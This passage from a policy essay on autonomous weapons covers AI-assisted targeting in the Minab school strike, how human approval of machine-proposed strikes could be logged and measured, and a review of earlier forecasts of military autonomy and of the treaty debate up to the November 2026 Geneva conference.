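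David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, which is plausible. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the Pentagon had not published their findings by 26 November. The public therefore doesn't know who approved the target, how long that person looked at it or what the screen showed.

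Newsweek reported in November that Maven had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, but people may have had longer than that to consider the school, because many teams can work at once and analysts may prepare a target long before a war.

If Petraeus is right, the person who approved the strike may have accepted Maven's recommendation without examining it, which would be automation bias, or may have checked it carefully against the same outdated intelligence. In the second case, more time and a more sceptical officer would have helped little, but a recent photograph might have saved the children. The Yeshiva World reported that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. That could help if the new check uses newer information. Otherwise it may only repeat the mistake and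 make officers more confident in it.

### What a log would have to record

Accident investigators can explain how approval failed, but they seldom study the occasions when it worked. In the month before Flight 655, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times, according to the US Department of Defense. Two of those aircraft were airliners, and both survived. Counting only the disasters makes human judgement look worse than it is. Experiments avoid that problem, but their participants are not under fire.

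Researchers would need records of ordinary decisions to find out whether officers usually approve strikes without really considering them. The simplest record is the time between a machine's proposal and the human's response. If officers routinely approve strikes within two seconds, they cannot be examining the video. A long delay is weaker evidence that an officer did examine it, since the officer may have been waiting for a weapon or talking to a colleague.

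The override rate, the share of proposals that people reject, does not show whether they catch the machine's errors. Suppose two officers each review 1,000 proposed targets, of which 50 are wrong, and each rejects 50. The first rejects 40 of the wrong targets and 10 of the right ones. The second rejects targets at random and catches two or three of the wrong ones. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the first prevents far more mistaken strikes. A very low rate may mean that the officer is careless or that the machine is rarely wrong.

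The important measure is therefore how much more likely people are to reject a wrong proposal than a right one. To calculate it, someone has to establish what each target really was, including those that nobody attacked. That is difficult in a war, but armed forces could do it in exercises by mixing known false targets into the proposals, much as airports insert images of guns into the images that baggage screeners check. They could also have some officers judge the same targets without seeing the machine's recommendation, to find out whether the recommendation helps or misleads the officers who see it.

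Recording the decisions is technically feasible. The *Vincennes* tapes preserved many of the crew's button presses in 1988, although investigators could not recover the console actions of the captain and his two senior advisers. Gubrud and Altmann's proposed console would also record such decisions, but a state would have to release a record only if there was evidence that a weapon had attacked by itself. After a strike like the one in Minab, a government could show inspectors that a human had given the order without ever disclosing how long that person had looked at the school.

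## Was full autonomy inevitable? The forecasts and the record to 2026

Better displays, training and records would make human approval worth more only while armed forces still ask for it. Writers in 2009 also disagreed about how long they would keep asking. Singer wrote that autonomous armed robots were coming because they "make too much sense to the people that matter." Krishnan thought no state able to build the technology would give it up, because it promised too much. The founders of ICRAC believed states could still prohibit it by treaty.

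These claims are hard to compare because "inevitable" can refer either to the invention of a weapon or to its use. Contratto (2011), a US Air Force test pilot, separated the two in his Air War College paper, *The Decline of the Military Ethos and Profession of Arms*. He expected that robots able to find and kill targets alone would "eventually exist", perhaps much sooner than many people thought. But he wrote that they would change the battlefield in this way only "if we allow it", and he wanted to prohibit their offensive use, though he accepted automatic defences such as Patriot and Phalanx. He saw no moral difference between a death by robot and a death by cruise missile, and objected mainly to what delegating the decision would do to the military profession. Someone can therefore be sure that the weapon will be invented and still think a prohibition worthwhile. Most of the evidence that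 Singer and Krishnan offered concerned invention and demand.

### Forty-three other countries

Singer found pressures towards autonomy inside the American forces that would exist even if the United States had no rivals, and competition adds another. In his interview for Dabringer's volume, he counted 43 other countries working on military robots, including Britain, China and Belarus. Hezbollah had flown drones against Israel, and some college students in Pennsylvania had negotiated with a private military company to rent military-grade drones for use in Sudan. Singer also warned Americans not to count on keeping their lead, pointing out that the British invented the tank but the Germans worked out how to use it better.

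This is good evidence that no single country could stop the spread of military robots by abstaining. Like Krishnan's figure of more than 40 states, it is weaker evidence about autonomy, because a country that builds a bomb-disposal robot would not necessarily let a machine choose whom to kill.

The arms race could also give states a reason to negotiate a treaty. Suppose two rivals would both prefer that neither had autonomous weapons, but each fears being the only one without them. Then both will build them. An agreement could prevent this, provided that each could tell whether the other was keeping it. Krishnan's doubts about inspecting software therefore matter a great deal.

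### How Sharkey came to "evitability"

In his own 2009 interview for Dabringer, Sharkey said he agreed with Arkin on one thing, that autonomous armed robots "seem to be inevitable." He thought the same of the spread of drones. He wanted governments to discuss a treaty, but he expected less from one than he later would. He said treaties were useful for setting moral standards, though some countries never signed them and others could give notice and leave.

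Three years later, in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) called for a worldwide ban. "Evitable" means avoidable, and he took the word from Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict". The choice is odd because, at the end of the story, human conflicts are avoidable but the machines are inevitable.

Sharkey does not mention in the article that he had changed his mind. The facts had hardly become more encouraging, since he now counted more than fifty states that had or were developing military robots, and he thought American plans to take people out of the loop were well under way. But he had since helped to found a committee, signed the Berlin Statement, and taken the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions as his model for a ban. He probably still thought, like Singer, that autonomous weapons would come if nobody acted.

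The article's legal case rests on distinction, proportionality and accountability. Much of it repeats Sharkey's earlier arguments against Arkin, but he adds a useful example of a weapon that discriminates without meeting the legal standard. The Israeli Harpy circles until it detects a radar signal, checks its database to see whether the radar is friendly, and dives on it if not. It cannot determine whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft battery or the roof of a school.

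Sharkey separates an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon that does the least harm, and the US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". He writes that if 200 children are in a school near the target, such software might mean that fifty die instead of all 200. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. Arkin's prototype could avoid this decision only because a person had filled in a table of acceptable damage beforehand.

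### A number called guilt

Sharkey thought that the main obstacle to a ban was the way people talked about robots. His best example comes from Arkin's book. Arkin proposed that a robot keep a number, V_guilt, that goes up each time the machine registers an ethical violation, for which it depends on human input. The rule is:

IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = ∅

Max_guilt is a fixed threshold, and P_l-ethical is the set of lethal actions open to the robot. When that set is empty (∅), the robot stops firing. Sharkey compares the mechanism to a thermostat, which turns off the heat at a set temperature. If Arkin had called the number a "weapons disabler", nobody would have thought that the robot had a conscience. Sharkey feared that lawmakers who heard about guilty and compassionate robots would expect engineers to solve the moral problem soon and would see no need for a ban. He could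 cite support from inside the Pentagon, where a Defense Science Board task force warned in July 2012 that treating unmanned systems as if they could reason about morality distracted from designing proper rules for their use.

Sharkey is right about the word, but a weapons disabler may save lives whatever Arkin calls it. Arkin's claim that robots could behave better than soldiers is a claim about how many people they would wrongly kill, and criticizing his vocabulary does not settle that. Sharkey also makes the case for a ban depend on the technology failing, at least when he argues from the principle of distinction. He suspected that telling civilians from combatants as well as a human does might be impossible for a computer, though he conceded in a footnote that some unforeseen event could change his view.

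His argument about timing does not depend on this. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be illegal, but a robot is not a weapon until someone arms it. Arming it may be a simple last step, as it was with the Predator in 2001. By then the armed forces have paid for the machine and the lawyers are under pressure to approve it. The one international arrangement that dealt with drones, the Missile Technology Control Regime, was voluntary and restricted only exports, chiefly of aircraft able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

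Sharkey also doubted that general legal principles would hold in an emergency. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. He could easily imagine judges being just as undecided about autonomous robots, and expected states to release the robots under much less pressure than a threat to their survival. He concluded that only an explicit ban would be enough. But a government that expects to lose a war may break an explicit ban too, as Germany's use of submarines suggests. A ban would have most of its effect in peacetime, by discouraging states from building the weapons and practising with them.

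### What happened to the model treaties

Coalitions of campaigning groups pushed for the 1997 landmine treaty, which by Sharkey's count 133 states signed, and the 2008 cluster munitions convention, which 107 adopted. The United States, Russia and China joined neither, but Sharkey wrote that there had been little substantial use of either weapon since. In 2009 he had observed that the United States behaved as if it had signed the landmine treaty. If so, a ban can influence states that reject it by making the weapon embarrassing to use.

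That argument was stronger in 2012 than it is now. Russia has used landmines and cluster munitions in Ukraine since 2022, and the United States has supplied Ukraine with both. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. Sharkey himself had pointed out this weakness in 2009. The treaties have not collapsed, and Fruet (2026) reports in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* that states were still meeting about cluster munitions in Laos in the autumn of 2026. But the restraint seems to have depended partly on the absence of a large war in Europe.

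There are other reasons to be careful with the comparison to landmines. Campaigners against mines could show photographs of people who had lost their legs, while ICRAC was asking states to give up a weapon that had hardly harmed anyone yet. The strongest armies also had limited use for mines, an old weapon, but expected autonomous weapons to give them an advantage. The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons is a closer precedent because states agreed to it before armies had fielded the weapons widely. They gave up little, however, because they could keep lasers for range-finding and guidance and had other ways to stop an enemy soldier.

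### "A question of when"

The best-known dated forecast in the debate comes from *Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human Out of the Loop*, a US Joint Forces Command study. Singer dates it to 2005 and writes that it suggested autonomous robots would be the norm on the battlefield within 20 years.

The study is older than that. *Robots on the Battlefield*, a Robotic Nation blog post of 8 August 2003, quotes the Command's press release about it. *Battlefield Robots!!*, a forum post by the user DAD, reproduces the whole release and notes that it went online on 1 August. The team was then still at work and was holding a workshop at Johns Hopkins University. A librarian at the Naval War College gives the report's number as 03-10, which also points to 2003. In both copies of the release, the opening sentences give 2005 as the date by which robots would become the norm, but the date further down is 2025.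 The 2005 date is almost certainly a misprint and may have caused Singer's mistake, though his arithmetic still leads to the right year.

The report is hard to find. The librarian searched for it in the Pentagon's technical archive in 2014, after the Command had closed, and did not find it. The fullest account is *Robotics Concepts Take Shape*, an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. It quotes Gordon Johnson, who led the study, and Russ Richards, who directed the group that produced it.

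Johnson called the machines "tactical autonomous combatants". Commanders would give them broad missions, and the machines would cooperate to carry them out within programmed rules of engagement. He thought they would change tactics as much as the tank had. Planners usually assume that a human force can't fight effectively after losing 35% of its strength, but an enemy would have to destroy every machine. A commander could also sacrifice all of them to weaken a position before the soldiers arrived. Johnson set three conditions: the robots had to be at least as good as people, take people out of danger, and be cheaper.

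The title overstates Johnson's forecast. According to the press release, the robots would operate "largely autonomously with some limited human supervision", which in many cases would put a human on the loop. He forecast only that such robots "might" be the norm by as early as 2025, and he counted a vehicle that delivers supplies by itself as a combatant.

Johnson was much firmer about the long run. He told AFCEA that an enemy would one day use such machines and that the only question was when. Richards imagined that every country would eventually have them. But both men also wanted the Pentagon to create an office to coordinate the work. Johnson thought it was necessary because of what he called the "can't do" loop, in which people who think something is impossible don't plan for it. Without a plan nobody runs experiments, and without experiments nobody can write requirements for industry,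 so the research is shelved and the thing stays impossible. Richards thought military culture would be the greatest hurdle. If the programme could fail because officers disliked it or because nobody set up an office, it was not strictly inevitable. Their forecast was partly a sales pitch, and Singer's readers could have judged it better had they known that.

### The forecasts in 2026

Drones are now an ordinary part of war, but most are not what Johnson described. Large armed drones such as the Reaper still have crews on the ground. In Ukraine, where both sides use small attack drones in enormous numbers, a pilot typically watches the video and picks the target. Some of these drones can lock on to a target that the pilot has marked and fly the last stretch alone, which helps when jamming cuts the link. Officers had anticipated this problem when they told Singer that they needed a backup plan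 for jamming. The pilot has still chosen the target, but may no longer be able to call off the attack.

Some weapons can go further, and those Heller cites from Libya, Syria, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine all have a fully autonomous mode. It is much harder to establish how often anyone has used that mode against people, because wreckage does not show which mode a weapon was in and armies have little reason to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot reliably count the attacks made without human approval or estimate their share of all attacks. The trend towards autonomy is clearer than the extent of its use. Samuel Bendett and David Kirichenko's essay on Ukraine in Modern War Institute's *Autonomy Papers 2* (2026) has "the Accelerating Autonomous Arms Race" in its title, and another contribution to the same collection is about "imagining" a drone corps for the US Army.

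Other forecasts from the period can also be checked. Singer quoted an Air Force lieutenant general who thought it reasonable to expect wars with tens of thousands of robots. According to Contratto, Singer's book also repeated a projection that by 2029 a $1,000 computer would have the power of 1,000 human brains. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* summarised the Pentagon's roadmap for 2005 to 2030, in which robot aircraft would take on airlift, long-range strike and air combat. Krishnan expected unmanned systems to have mainly defensive roles. Sharkey thought in 2012 that within fifty years machines might have some limited ability to discriminate visually in narrow circumstances.

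| Forecast | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Forces Command: autonomous robots might be the norm in battle | 2025 | Late. Drones are the norm, but most have a pilot |
| The general quoted by Singer: wars with tens of thousands of robots | No date | Came true in Ukraine |
| Krishnan: mainly defensive roles | No date | Wrong for drones, which armies use heavily for attack |
| Sharkey: limited visual discrimination in narrow settings | 2062 | Came true decades early |
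| The computer projection in Singer's book | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Pentagon roadmap: robot aircraft for airlift, strike and air combat | 2030 | Not yet due |

Military planners expected autonomy too soon, and Sharkey underestimated what cameras and software would be able to recognise. His larger doubt, about whether machines can judge who is a combatant, is the subject of his bet with Arkin and remains open. Even if the projection about computing power came true, it would prove little, because a fast computer cannot necessarily distinguish a farmer carrying a rifle from a combatant.

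There is also little sign of the taboo Krishnan hoped for on using autonomous weapons in internal wars, where less is at stake. Libya and Syria, two of Heller's four examples, were civil wars, though foreign forces took part in both. An outside power with little at stake may even find such a war a convenient place to try out a new weapon.

A forecast that is a few years late does not refute the claim that autonomy was inevitable, because that claim is consistent with almost any delay. But Singer and Johnson expected these weapons to become normal, and after more than twenty years armed forces still put a person in charge of most attacks on people. The strike on the school in Minab showed that this person may not really make the decision. ICRAC can't take credit for the delay, since no treaty that could have caused it has been in force. Technical difficulty, cost and officers' distrust of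 the machines are likelier explanations, and better software may remove all three obstacles.

### Geneva, November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also bans blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The convention's review conference of 16 to 20 November 2026 gave states a chance to start negotiating a binding text. Before the conference, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* whether it would be another missed opportunity.

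Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that a dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the opening of the talks. On the third day, in the statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross told states that they had to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. When Singer was researching *Wired for War*, people at the same organisation had told him that they had no time for robots. By the campaign Stop Killer Robots' own count, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, 98 states favoured binding rules by the middle of the week.

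On 20 November, the conference did not agree to negotiate legally binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). A group of government experts will continue drafting rules until 2028 and will also recommend whether they should be legally binding.

Sixteen years after the Berlin Statement, states are working on a draft but have not agreed on a prohibition. The supporters could still take the route that Sharkey recommended in 2012. The states that wanted to ban mines and cluster munitions stopped waiting for consensus and wrote their treaties elsewhere, without the largest military powers. The 98 states that support "binding rules" are nearly as many as the 107 that adopted the cluster munitions convention, though they may disagree about what the rules should forbid. A treaty of this kind would not bind Russia or the United States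 unless they joined. It could still make autonomous attacks on people embarrassing for its members' allies and make it harder for companies in member countries to supply the weapons, which is roughly what the landmine treaty achieved before 2022.
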